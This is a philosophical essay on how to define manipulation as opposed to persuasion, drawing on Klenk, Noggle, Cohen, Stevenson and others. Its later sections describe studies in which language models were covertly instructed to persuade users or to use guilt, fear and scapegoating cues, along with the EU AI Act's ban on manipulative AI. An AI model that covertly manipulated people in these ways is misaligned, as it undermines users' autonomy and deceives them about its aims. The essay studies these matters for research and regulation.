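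The interview suit is also a problem for the indifference view. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) agrees that dressing up for an interview doesn't look like manipulation. But most applicants wear a suit because it makes a good impression, and don't ask whether it reveals any reason to hire them. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the employer that the applicant takes the job seriously. This is true of some applicants, but others just wear what their friends told them to wear.

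Klenk can accept some of these results because he doesn't think manipulation is always bad. But if explaining that a stove is hot can be manipulation, his definition doesn't explain much of the difference between manipulation and rational persuasion.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk turns his second condition into a test of whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. He notices that someone who can communicate with Mr Spock, the perfectly logical character from *Star Trek*, only by written proofs would pass this test however devious he was, because every available method would reveal reasons. Klenk adds a second test of whether the chosen method would in fact have revealed reasons, and he counts anyone who fails either test as a manipulator.

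The addition doesn't seem to help with Spock, because the proofs pass the second test too. It also counts unlucky people as manipulators. Suppose a doctor chooses a chart because he thinks it will help his patient understand, but it only confuses her. He would fail the second test, even though he hasn't manipulated her and has only explained the treatments badly.

Massimo Renzo's account requires more than indifference to reasons. He says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators do this by exploiting the target's ability to act on reasons rather than bypassing it, which fits Sarah Buss's observation that they rely on their targets to choose. The account also describes Irving's guilt trip well. Tonya has excellent reasons to stay away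 from her partner, but Irving gets her to do so out of guilt over the trouble she has caused.

Renzo, like Noggle, defines manipulation partly by the failure the influencer aims at. On this definition the mother at the stove isn't manipulating her daughter, because she isn't trying to make her fail in any way. But the definition also has to specify whether the reasons that count are the ones a person has or the ones he thinks he has. Jacques, who killed himself after his cousin argued him out of his faith, responded well to the reasons he thought he had but badly to the reasons he probably had. The encyclopedia says that accounts like Renzo's are difficult to evaluate until someone settles this question.

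### Two verdicts on the doctor

The doctor who wants his patient to have the operation shows how far Noggle and Klenk disagree. Some of his methods need to appear twice, because the verdict depends on why he chooses them:

| What the doctor does | Noggle's 1996 account | Klenk's account |
|---|---|---|
| Shows her sound evidence so that she can see why surgery is better | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
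| Shows her the same evidence only because it is what works on her | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| Invents a statistic | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Makes her feel guilt that he thinks she doesn't deserve | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Makes her feel guilt that he thinks she does deserve | Not manipulative | Manipulative, if he chose guilt only because it works |
| Threatens to stop treating her | Probably not manipulative | Possibly manipulative |
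| Openly stops the supply of tablets | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

Noggle and Klenk both condemn the invented statistic. Noggle probably wouldn't count the threat as manipulation, because it gives the patient a real reason to choose surgery and her fear is justified. Klenk allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. When the doctor stops the supply of tablets, he changes the patient's situation. Noggle would rather call this "manoeuvring" or perhaps "railroading", but Klenk's two conditions have no exception for it.

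Noggle's account has trouble with a doctor who thinks his patient deserves to feel guilty. Suppose he believes that sick people owe it to their families to get better quickly, and he talks about her selfishness until she cries and signs the form. Noggle could call him cruel or pushy, but would have to say that he was counselling her rather than manipulating her. Most patients would say that he had manipulated them, even after learning that he was sincere.

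Klenk's account has trouble with cases where the evidence is sound. Two doctors might show their patients the same figures and explain them in the same words. One wants his patient to understand, while the other would have lied if he had thought a lie would work better. We might well call the second doctor a manipulative person, but it is harder to say that he manipulated this patient, since she heard what an honest doctor would have told her and made up her mind in the same way.

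The two doctors also show that "process" can mean different things. The same process changes both patients' minds, but the doctors differ in how they chose what to say. If we call Klenk's account a process definition, "process" has to mean the process of choosing a method, which we couldn't discover by studying the patient.

### Manipulating without meaning to

Noggle's account seems to imply that Kate Manne's Joan doesn't manipulate her relatives by giving them extravagant gifts. She doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, and even if she did, she would presumably think their guilt was appropriate, because she thinks they neglect her.

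Klenk says his account has the advantage of allowing for unintentional manipulation. He writes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that people who sulk, charm and apply pressure may be "consciously or unconsciously, consumed by a need to get what they want". If Joan wants attention and sends whatever gifts she senses will get it, she can meet both of his conditions without thinking about guilt. But she must still be aiming at something. If she sends the gifts only because she enjoys choosing them, their effect on her relatives is an accident, and she doesn't meet Klenk's first condition.

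Marcia Baron's view is close to Klenk's. She thinks a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it. Calling Joan "reckless" seems to suggest that she could have noticed the risk and didn't bother to. Baron also describes manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to go too far in influencing others, and contrasts it with the fault of someone who won't even try to stop a drunk friend from driving home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can go too far without manipulating anyone. Someone who keeps giving you sound arguments about a decision that is yours to make, after you have asked him to stop, is influencing you too much but isn't manipulating you.

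Klenk discusses software that keeps whichever version of a website sells most. The software may have no intentions at all, but it might adopt a "roach motel", a design that makes it easy to sign up for a service and tiresome to cancel. The website's owner never meant to trap anyone, and may not even know how the page works. Klenk thinks the owner may still be acting manipulatively, because they were happy to use whatever worked.

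Klenk also applies his criterion to the system itself, by looking at a method's function instead of anyone's aim. A video site's recommendation is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and not to reveal a reason to watch the video. The system doesn't have to want anything or know what a reason is.

Klenk's criterion picks out something worth worrying about, because nothing stops a system that keeps whatever works from settling on a trick. But customers might respond best to a page with a clear price and an accurate product description, and the same software would keep that page for the same reason it would have kept the roach motel. By his criterion, the honest page seems just as manipulative, although it would be strange for a customer to complain about it. The objection to the roach motel seems to be about what it does to people who try to leave.

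### Being manipulated

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a separate account of what happens to the target. Klenk points out that "manipulation" can refer to either a process or its result, and argues that manipulating someone and being manipulated need different definitions. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Othello's beliefs are flawed in the same way in both versions, so the flaw can't depend on what sort of thing Iago is.

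Manipulated beliefs can also be true. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello would have been right, but he could still complain about how he came to believe it. So Klenk rejects the idea that a manipulated belief must be faulty. He proposes instead that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". Iago wrongs Othello by ignoring his right to have reasons revealed to him, and this wrong explains why Othello kills Desdemona. If Othello had suspected her because of a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

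This makes moral judgement part of the definition, so we can no longer establish that someone was manipulated before asking whether anyone wronged him. The definition may also cover too much. Klenk mentions underpasses deliberately built low, which kept certain classes of people away from desirable places such as beaches. An injustice explains why those people stayed at home, but it would be odd to call this manipulation, since they couldn't get to the beach. Klenk could reply that the injustice doesn't explain their behaviour in the relevant sense, but he would then have to describe how an injustice must work on someone's mind for her behaviour to be manipulated.

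## Can the process be observed apart from its effects?

Suppose you have transcripts of the doctor's conversations with his patients, but with the patients' choices of treatment removed. If manipulation is defined by how it works, you should still be able to identify at least the patients he tried to manipulate.

Some of them would be easy to find. You could see that he called one patient selfish for dragging things out, and you could check the statistic he gave another. But the transcripts wouldn't show that he had stopped the supply of tablets, or that he chose sound evidence only because it works. A process definition that nobody could apply to the transcripts could still be correct, but it would be of little use to anyone who wants to stop manipulation before it succeeds. People who study and regulate AI systems have had to try applying one, because they want to judge a system before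 millions of people use it.

### Counting techniques

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion in which the influencer deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. In their view, the process itself always does some harm, whether or not it also leads to a harmful outcome.

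They took this approach from the 2024 paper *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which separated harms of process from harms of outcome. That paper conceded that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach, for example, might cite proven health benefits and shame a client about his body in the same conversation.

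Akbulut and colleagues deal with such mixtures by looking for particular techniques in each of the model's replies. With advice from outside experts, they chose eight, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of outsiders
- casting doubt on other people and institutions as sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
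- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model read the replies and marked any cues it found. The researchers then calculated the share of replies with at least one cue. They could do this without knowing whether anyone had changed their mind.

The researchers measured success separately, in nine studies with 10,101 people. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy studies, people rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100, learned more about it, and rated it again. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the other studies, people divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

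About a third of the participants only read cards with one-sided arguments. Another third talked to the model, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side but had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive them. For the rest, the researchers told the model to use the manipulative cues. These are the results for public policy:

| What people encountered | Replies with a cue | Strengthened their view | Changed sides |
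|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Not measured | 47% | 31% |
| Model with a covert goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% |
| Model told to use cues | 30.3% | 56% | 49% |

The third column covers people who were neutral or already agreed with the cards or the model, and the fourth covers people who initially disagreed. When the model was told to use cues, the share of replies that contained one more than tripled, but there was no statistically significant difference in how many people moved.

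The instruction to use cues made a difference in some of the other studies. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their view when the model had this instruction, compared with 42% when it had only the covert goal. In health, 55% changed sides, compared with 41%. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the judge's accuracy, so we can't tell whether more frequent cues explain these differences.

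People were less likely to be swayed when the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

More frequent use of the techniques didn't reliably predict more success, so counting cues isn't a reliable way to forecast a system's influence. This is no objection to defining manipulation by its process, because such a definition has to cover failed attempts too, such as a father's guilt trip that doesn't work.

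A bigger problem is that the count depends on which process we look for. The model had a covert goal in all these conversations. If manipulation is deception about one's intentions, as Bělohrad thinks, the model was plausibly manipulating everyone it talked to. Yet when it had only the covert goal, over 90% of its replies contained no cue. Even the cards left out the other side, much as Anna did when she argued with Bob about abortion.

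### A chatbot with a hidden aim

We can also look for hidden influence directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they gave one group a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening. A second group kept the ordinary chatbot throughout. A third also kept it, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

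Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable, about a tenth the size of the open one.

The two groups differed in more than whether the influence was hidden, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding an influence makes it weak. Although the researchers tried to create openings for the topic, 40% of the covert group never encountered it. That doesn't explain the whole gap, since Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was still only about a fifth of the open one. But even when the chatbot raised basic income covertly, the sentences that named it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.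 To isolate the effect of covertness, we would need to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them what the chatbot was trying to do.

Even that experiment wouldn't settle whether covertness is what makes influence manipulative, because the hidden-influence definition is about what manipulation is, not whether it works. If the definition is right, the chatbot was attempting to manipulate people, mostly without success.

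The study shows that influence can be powerful without being hidden. People rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, yet it still influenced them. We therefore can't infer from a large effect that anything was hidden from the person.

The chatbot's openness also does not prove that it was persuading people rationally. It argued against whichever view of basic income each person held. On Gorin's account, this deliberate failure to track reasons could make the open conversation as manipulative as the covert ones.

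Velez and colleagues also suggest a way to detect covert persuasion without measuring anyone's opinions. The persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could ask the chatbot the same questions at different times and look for a new political slant. If the answers had changed, the auditors would still have to work out why, because a chatbot might also change its answers after learning of a new study.

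### Technique and harm in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act combines process and outcome. It prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and this must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

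A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, but has to predict the technique's effects. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* give the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. The Commission discusses this chatbot under a heading about manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to do significant harm. This suggests that harm helps determine whether manipulation is illegal but isn't part of the definition of manipulation.

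The dispute over intention also applies to the term "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines say that a system can meet this condition even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone, for instance if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. If the manipulative behaviour is merely incidental, the system doesn't meet the condition as long as its provider has taken appropriate precautions.

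In its guidelines, the Commission also tries to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. It describes persuasion as being open about its aims and giving people accurate, relevant information they can evaluate for themselves. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as to reason. Manipulation uses covert techniques "in most cases", often exploits people's weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at their expense. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the Commission doesn't treat secrecy as essential.

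Whether a technique counts as manipulation can depend on consent. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an app that teaches a language through subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if it is open about this and its users freely agree to it. The same flashed images could count as manipulation in another app, so an inspector couldn't decide by studying the images alone. The Commission adds that systems that comply with data protection and similar laws are more likely to be using lawful persuasion. An inspector can check for compliance, but the standard of acceptable influence then comes from other laws.

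The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the accompanying notice, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative techniques". Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, had criticised a draft for leaving such terms undefined. They also wanted the ban to cover changes to people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a system might change what someone wants long before this affects what she does. The final text refers only to behaviour.

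*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, an explanation by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports that the EU's 2026 amendment to the Act added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate material depicting child sexual abuse. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The 2025 guidelines don't cover them, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still refers readers to the guidelines for the original prohibitions.

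### Measuring intent and covertness

Franklin and colleagues take their definition of manipulation from Carroll and colleagues, who say that a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that intent and covertness are each hard to establish.

Henry Ashton's definition of intent depends on what a system foresaw and whether it benefits. To apply a definition like this, a researcher usually needs to know how the system represents the world and what it is trying to achieve. A language model doesn't store either in a form that a researcher can simply read. Tools for examining a model's internal workings may eventually help, but a system's concepts could also differ so much from ours that we wouldn't recognize its plan to influence someone.

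Leaving intent out creates a different problem. While a system is learning, it may try things at random, and one of them may be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think a definition is too lax if it counts this as manipulation even when the system doesn't do it consistently. One might therefore look for a pattern over many conversations, but then no single transcript would be enough to identify manipulation.

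We can ask people whether they noticed anything, so covertness seems easier to measure, but they may be wrong about how a system works, and even its designers may not fully understand it. The question can also give them the idea, since people tend to agree with what a questioner suggests.

Velez and colleagues partly avoided this last difficulty by asking the same questions of people who had used the ordinary chatbot. The covert group agreed 0.13 points more strongly, on a five-point scale, that their chatbot was trying to persuade them. This shows that, on average, they were slightly aware of the hidden persuasion. We can't tell from this average which people saw through the chatbot, or whether those who felt it was biased knew what it was biased about.

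We would also have to decide what people must be unaware of. Someone may know that a video site recommends videos but not how it chooses them, or know how it chooses them but not that it has changed her tastes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will suit every context, but they think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. Franklin and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide, because people can recognise a guilt trip.

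### What a rater has to know already

Counting the manipulative techniques in a reply avoids some of these problems, because a rater can read the reply without knowing what the system intended or what the listener noticed. But the rater still has to recognise the techniques. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases.

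On a small sample of the harder cases, the experts didn't agree closely with either the automated judge or ordinary people. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below zero with ordinary people, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Better training for raters might help, but the definitions of the cues suggest a deeper reason for the disagreement.

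The researchers define an appeal to fear as stirring up "excessive" negative emotions by exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones, and scapegoating as blaming someone "unfairly". To apply these definitions, a rater needs a view about how much fear a danger deserves and who is really to blame. One of the study's cards argues against live facial recognition by saying that the technology has put innocent people in jail. Whether this is a fair warning or fearmongering depends on how often that happens and how much it should matter, and a rater can't determine either from the card's wording.

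The definition of an appeal to guilt has no such qualification. It covers making someone feel that she has acted wrongly or harmed others, so Janice's father uses the technique both when he talks her out of her holiday and when he tells her to return the money she embezzled. A rater could apply this definition more consistently, but would count some honest moral criticism as manipulation. Adding the word "undeserved" would exclude the second case, but the rater would then have to decide whether Janice deserves to feel guilty.

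The same goes for casting doubt on other sources, as a doctor does when he tells a patient that a newspaper has misreported a drug trial. He may be right. A rater could not tell his warning from an attempt to isolate her from good advice without knowing something about the trial and about when it is reasonable to distrust a newspaper.

Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, which would spare raters these judgements. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Its purpose is to change what students believe, and the students may have asked for that help. A rater who wants to exclude the system has to explain what makes teaching a good way to change someone's mind.

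## Do persuasion and manipulation differ in kind at all?

A rater who has to explain what makes teaching a good way to change someone's mind may start to doubt that persuasion and manipulation differ in kind. Perhaps we say "persuasion" when we approve of an influence and "manipulation" when we don't. If so, every definition would fail, because it would have no other difference to describe.

Some people suspect that persuasion and manipulation don't differ in kind. They base this on a theory of what moral language is for, on the variety of manipulation, or on doubts about free will. Others think the difference may be real but that we can manage without defining it.

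### Moral language as influence

Emotivism is the theory that moral statements express attitudes such as approval and encourage other people to share them. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed it most fully in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. In his rough first model, "this is good" means something like "I approve of this; do so as well".

Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. A brother and sister disagree in belief if they differ about what a care home for their father would cost. They disagree in attitude if they want different things, even when they agree about every fact. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, and this can help with disagreements in attitude, though some of those may remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie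 Stevenson* reports his conclusion that people may have to use nonrational methods to settle such disputes, if they can settle them at all.

Stevenson also had a very broad notion of a reason. *Charles L. Stevenson* (2013) quotes a passage in which he counts as a reason any factual statement that a speaker "considers likely to alter attitudes". Suppose the doctor tells his patient, truthfully, that a neighbour she can't stand chose the tablets. If he expects this to put her off them, he seems to have given her a reason in Stevenson's sense, just as he would by telling her the cure rate.

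Alasdair MacIntyre objected to emotivism in *After Virtue* (1981) because he thought it abolishes any genuine distinction between manipulative and non-manipulative relationships. In Kant's ethics, by contrast, you treat someone as an end by offering her what you take to be good reasons and letting her judge them, and merely as a means if you use whatever influence will work. MacIntyre thought this distinction depends on impersonal standards for what makes a reason good, which emotivism leaves no room for. The reading notes *After Virtue, Chapter 3* (2025) summarise one of his examples, the bureaucratic manager, who treats the organisation's ends as neutral and cares only about efficiency.

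MacIntyre was not an emotivist himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* says he diagnosed modern society as a "culture of emotivism", and he thought many people now talk and act as if the theory were true. *The Problems with Emotivism* (2000), a defence of his arguments, distinguishes emotivism as a theory of what moral language means from emotivism as a theory of what it does, and argues that both are false. If MacIntyre is right about what follows from emotivism, anyone confident that persuasion differs from manipulation can treat that consequence as a reason to reject the theory.

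### Telling, goading and guiding

Stevenson could object that he never treated all influence alike. He distinguished rational methods, which change people's attitudes by changing their beliefs, from what he called "persuasive" methods, which rely on the direct emotional impact of words, tone of voice and gesture. Most writers on manipulation use "persuasion" in almost the opposite sense. Stevenson didn't mean "rational" as praise. He thought that whether to use persuasive methods on a particular occasion was a further moral question, and that people could disagree in attitude about that too.

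This is a real difference in process, and an emotivist can describe it without any impersonal standards. But it doesn't separate manipulation from all other kinds of influence. The doctor's false statistic works by changing his patient's beliefs, just as his honest evidence does. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet works largely through feeling, as flattery does, even if it helps a smoker take the risk seriously. An emotivist could exclude the false statistic by requiring honesty, since he accepts that there are ordinary facts about tablets. That requirement wouldn't exclude what the doctor said about the neighbour, because it was true.

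R. M. Hare thought the emotivists had gone wrong at an earlier point, when they treated moral judgements as attempts to persuade. He thought this made moral judgements hard to distinguish from propaganda. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he distinguished telling someone to do something from getting him to do it. If a friend asks what she should do about a leaking roof and you say "Write to your landlord", you have told her what to do. If she doesn't want to and you try to talk her into it, you are doing something different.

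Hare's distinction between telling someone to do something and getting her to do it answers the claim that moral language is inherently a kind of pressure. It doesn't help much with manipulation, though, because persuading and manipulating are both ways of getting someone to do something. A doctor who shows his patient the evidence and one who makes her feel guilty are both doing more than telling her to have the operation.

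W. D. Falk's 1953 paper "Goading and Guiding" comes closer to the distinction we need. Goading someone means applying a stimulus to make him move, as a drover does to an ox, while guiding him means helping him see reasons so that he can direct himself. Falk thought that telling people what they ought to do is properly a way of guiding them. A friend guides a man when she asks how he would explain to his father that he plans to take over the house, whereas his sister goads him when she says that only a monster would consider a care home.

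MacIntyre would say that an emotivist isn't entitled to this distinction, because guiding requires reasons. But guiding may require only the kind of reasons Bernard Williams describes, which depend on a person's own motivations. She can still be wrong about these reasons, like a man who thinks he has reason to drink a glass of petrol because he mistakes it for gin. An emotivist could say that the cure rate bears on something the patient cares about, getting well, while her neighbour's choice bears on nothing she cares about. He would have difficulty only if she said she did care about being unlike her neighbour, and he wanted to call that a bad reason by any standard.

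Emotivism would therefore rule out a definition on which persuasion offers reasons that are good regardless of anyone's attitudes, but not one based on false beliefs, hidden influence, or reasons of the kind Williams describes.

A definition can itself be an attempt to persuade. Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which keep a word's emotional force but change what the word applies to, as in "True courage is knowing when to run." Leslie Allan explains that, for Stevenson, many philosophers' analyses of moral words were covert attempts to win people over in this way. "Manipulation" has plenty of emotional force, so a philosopher who says that nagging is "really" manipulation may partly be asking us to disapprove of nagging. This is a good reason to check what a definition leads us to condemn, but the definition could still describe a real difference.

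### Too many processes

Even if we can tell one process from another, too many may count as manipulation for a single definition to cover. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulative" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that we can't say exactly which combinations of features are enough to make something manipulative. This differs from the vagueness of "bald", where we can't say exactly how little hair a bald man must have. Ackerman's list of features, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, includes inhibiting rational deliberation, being unethical, deceiving, playing on non-rational impulses, shrewdness and pressure. She thinks no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

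Neither pressure nor deception is common to all manipulation. The friends who jeer at a boy until he smokes pressure him without deceiving him, and the person who says that Nicky isn't home on Wednesdays deceives the caller without any pressure. But showing that the features on Ackerman's list aren't common to all manipulation can't prove that no feature is. Noggle's Mistake Account, for instance, proposes one that isn't on the list.

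Cohen makes the more ambitious argument that neither process nor outcome can settle what counts as manipulation. In one of his cases about outcomes, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, though Gabby would be equally happy with option A. Daphne doesn't want to leave this to chance, so she gives Gabby good arguments for B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne gives her good arguments for C, and from there D seems like the natural next step. Gabby never reasons badly, and she ends up with something she was content with from the start. Cohen still thinks Daphne has manipulated her, because Gabby was a pawn in a plan she knew nothing about.

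Two other cases concern process. Maimonides, the medieval philosopher, wrote that a teacher sometimes has to give a somewhat inaccurate account of a difficult theorem so that pupils can understand an easier subject that depends on it. Cohen thinks this misleading process needn't be manipulation. In the other case, someone presents a valid proof, expecting his listener to be unable to follow it and too embarrassed to admit this, even to himself. Cohen calls this process immaculate but still considers it manipulation.

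The proof is a weaker example than it looks. If "process" means whatever changes the listener's mind, then the process is his embarrassment, which is hardly immaculate. A listener who heard the same words but followed the proof and accepted it would have gone through a different process. The teacher is harder to explain away. He may not be manipulating his pupils because people who take a beginners' course expect simplifications, but that expectation seems to be a fact about the situation, not about how the lesson works on their minds.

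### Operating a person like a machine

Cohen concludes that manipulation is a cluster concept. Such a concept has a set of features, none of them necessary, and a case is more typical the more of them it has. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), Cohen argues that a metaphor unites these features. On this view, seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing one person operate another like a machine, which Cohen calls "mechanification".

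He adds that argument and other kinds of influence are usually mixed together, often as two sides of the same act. As features of the influence gradually change, at some point we begin to see it as manipulation. There is no formula for finding this point, because the features can interact in countless ways, so we have to rely on perception.

Here is one way to apply the ten features Cohen lists to a clear case, Iago's manipulation of Othello, and a borderline one, Barnhill's example of baking cookies before an open day at a house you are selling.

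| Feature | Iago | The cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | To work on Othello's jealousy | To put visitors in a good mood |
| Intensity of the intention | Very strong | Mild |
| Getting into the target's head | Yes, he knows what Othello fears | Hardly, since most people like the smell |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | Yes | Hardly |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Yes | Slightly |
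| Lack of transparency | Yes | Partly, since some visitors will guess |
| Effect on the target | Disastrous | Probably small |
| For the influencer's own sake | Yes | Yes |
| Making the target a pawn in a larger plan | Yes | Hardly |
| Influence the target wouldn't expect | Yes, Othello trusts him | No, sellers always show a house at its best |

Iago has every feature to a high degree, while the cookies fully have only one. Barnhill counts the cookies as manipulation, and others will think she is being too strict. Cohen's theory makes sense of this disagreement, because the cookies are far from the typical examples but still resemble them somewhat.

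The theory also explains how a small change can alter our view. Suppose the estate agent tells you that one visitor has recently lost her mother, who used to bake ginger biscuits on Sundays. You move the viewing to a Sunday and bake some. You are still only making the house smell nice, but now you have worked out what will move her, you are exploiting her grief, and she wouldn't expect it. Nearly everyone would call this manipulation.

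The features explain these verdicts better than the metaphor does. A good maths teacher also knows which exercise will produce which insight in which pupil, and she may choose exercises as deliberately as an engineer chooses settings. If we don't see her as operating a machine, that seems to be because her pupils come to understand something, which is what a process definition would try to describe. Relying on perception also gives us no way to settle disputes. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't see open nagging as manipulation, while most other philosophers do. Cohen reasonably accepts that some disagreement about cases is legitimate, but this means we can't use his theory to decide who is right.

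Cohen (2025) doesn't use mechanification as a moral criticism either. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he agrees that manipulation is essentially treating people as if they were machines, but denies that this necessarily shows them disrespect.

### Vague or false?

If manipulation shades into persuasion, that alone is no problem for a process definition. We can define baldness by how much hair a man has, even though nobody can say exactly how little makes him bald. A definition based on hidden influence could similarly allow for influences that are only partly hidden.

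Cohen's list creates a more serious problem for defining manipulation by how it works. Only four of his ten features clearly concern how the influence works on the target: getting into her head, exploiting a vulnerability, bypassing or subverting her rational control, and lack of transparency. Another four concern the influencer's aims, and the remaining two concern the effect on the target and what she would expect. If the features outside the process help make an act manipulative, then two acts could work on people in exactly the same way even though only one is manipulation. A definition based on process alone would then be false, even if its boundary were made vaguer.

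We can test this with an example from the philosopher Sophie Gibert, which *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024) discusses. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he will take risks and play badly. Someone could use the same taunt to make a colleague gamble with his savings. The taunt could work on both men in the same way, by hurting their pride, but only the opponent has reason to expect to be taunted.

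If the taunt on the court isn't manipulation, then how an influence works isn't enough to make it manipulation. But we could also say that both men are manipulated, and that manipulation is acceptable in a game. Parmer agrees that the taunt is manipulation, since he thinks Gibert's cases count as manipulation on any reasonable theory. People's expectations would then help determine whether manipulation is wrong, but not whether something is manipulation. This seems the better description, because a player who lost his temper and the match could say "She manipulated me" without accusing her of breaking any rule.

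That reply works less well for Daphne, because only her plan separates her from an honest adviser. Gabby would work through the same arguments in the same order with either of them. A process definition would have to include how Daphne chose the arguments, or at least Gabby's ignorance of the plan, to count the scheme as manipulation.

### Whose will is it?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future AI systems, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that our everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We tend to imagine that a person's decisions start in their will, with no earlier causes. On this picture, someone has manipulated you if your action started in their will and not in yours. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, the press seems to be Bob's doing.

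Byrnes thinks there is no fact about where an action really starts, since all our decisions and desires have earlier causes in our bodies, upbringing and surroundings. He suggests that we instead label an influence by how we feel about it, calling it counsel or inspiration if we like it and manipulation if we don't. He points out that there is a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, but not one called *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*.

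He wants a definition for a fairly specialised purpose, which is to restrain an AI system even if it could predict people far better than we can. He guesses that no such definition exists. He fears that such a system would come to model human choices as one more physical process that responds to outside influence, and would then have no use for the idea of leaving a choice to the person.

Some readers of his post replied that we don't need free will to describe manipulation. One of them gave a simple account of deceptive manipulation, in which one agent tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give him false beliefs, and he then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. This account covers Bob and the button. It leaves out guilt trips and nagging, but it shows that at least one kind of manipulation can be described in terms of causes, beliefs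 and preferences.

Another reader compared manipulation with wanting, which we may imagine as mysterious even though engineers can say quite precisely what it means for a system to control something (roughly, it pushes an error towards zero). Byrnes answered that a confused everyday idea can have a well-defined counterpart that shares many of its connotations, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the two are "really" the same. This concedes a good deal, because someone who wants to define manipulation could be satisfied with the well-defined idea if it gave the right answer in most cases.

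Another dispute was about facts that change what people want. Max Harms suggested, as a stopgap, that an AI system should avoid changing a person's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even facts can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he meant only what a person wants for its own sake. If you learn that a shop is closed, you give up your plan to go there, but you still want whatever you were going to buy. He admitted that he also worried that a system might warp his values by telling him a series of true statements.

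Harms's distinction helps with the shop example, but it doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation in general. The friend who made a man see his plan for his father's house differently may have changed something he cared about for its own sake, and she did it by persuasion. The doctor's false statistic leaves his patient's basic wishes unchanged.

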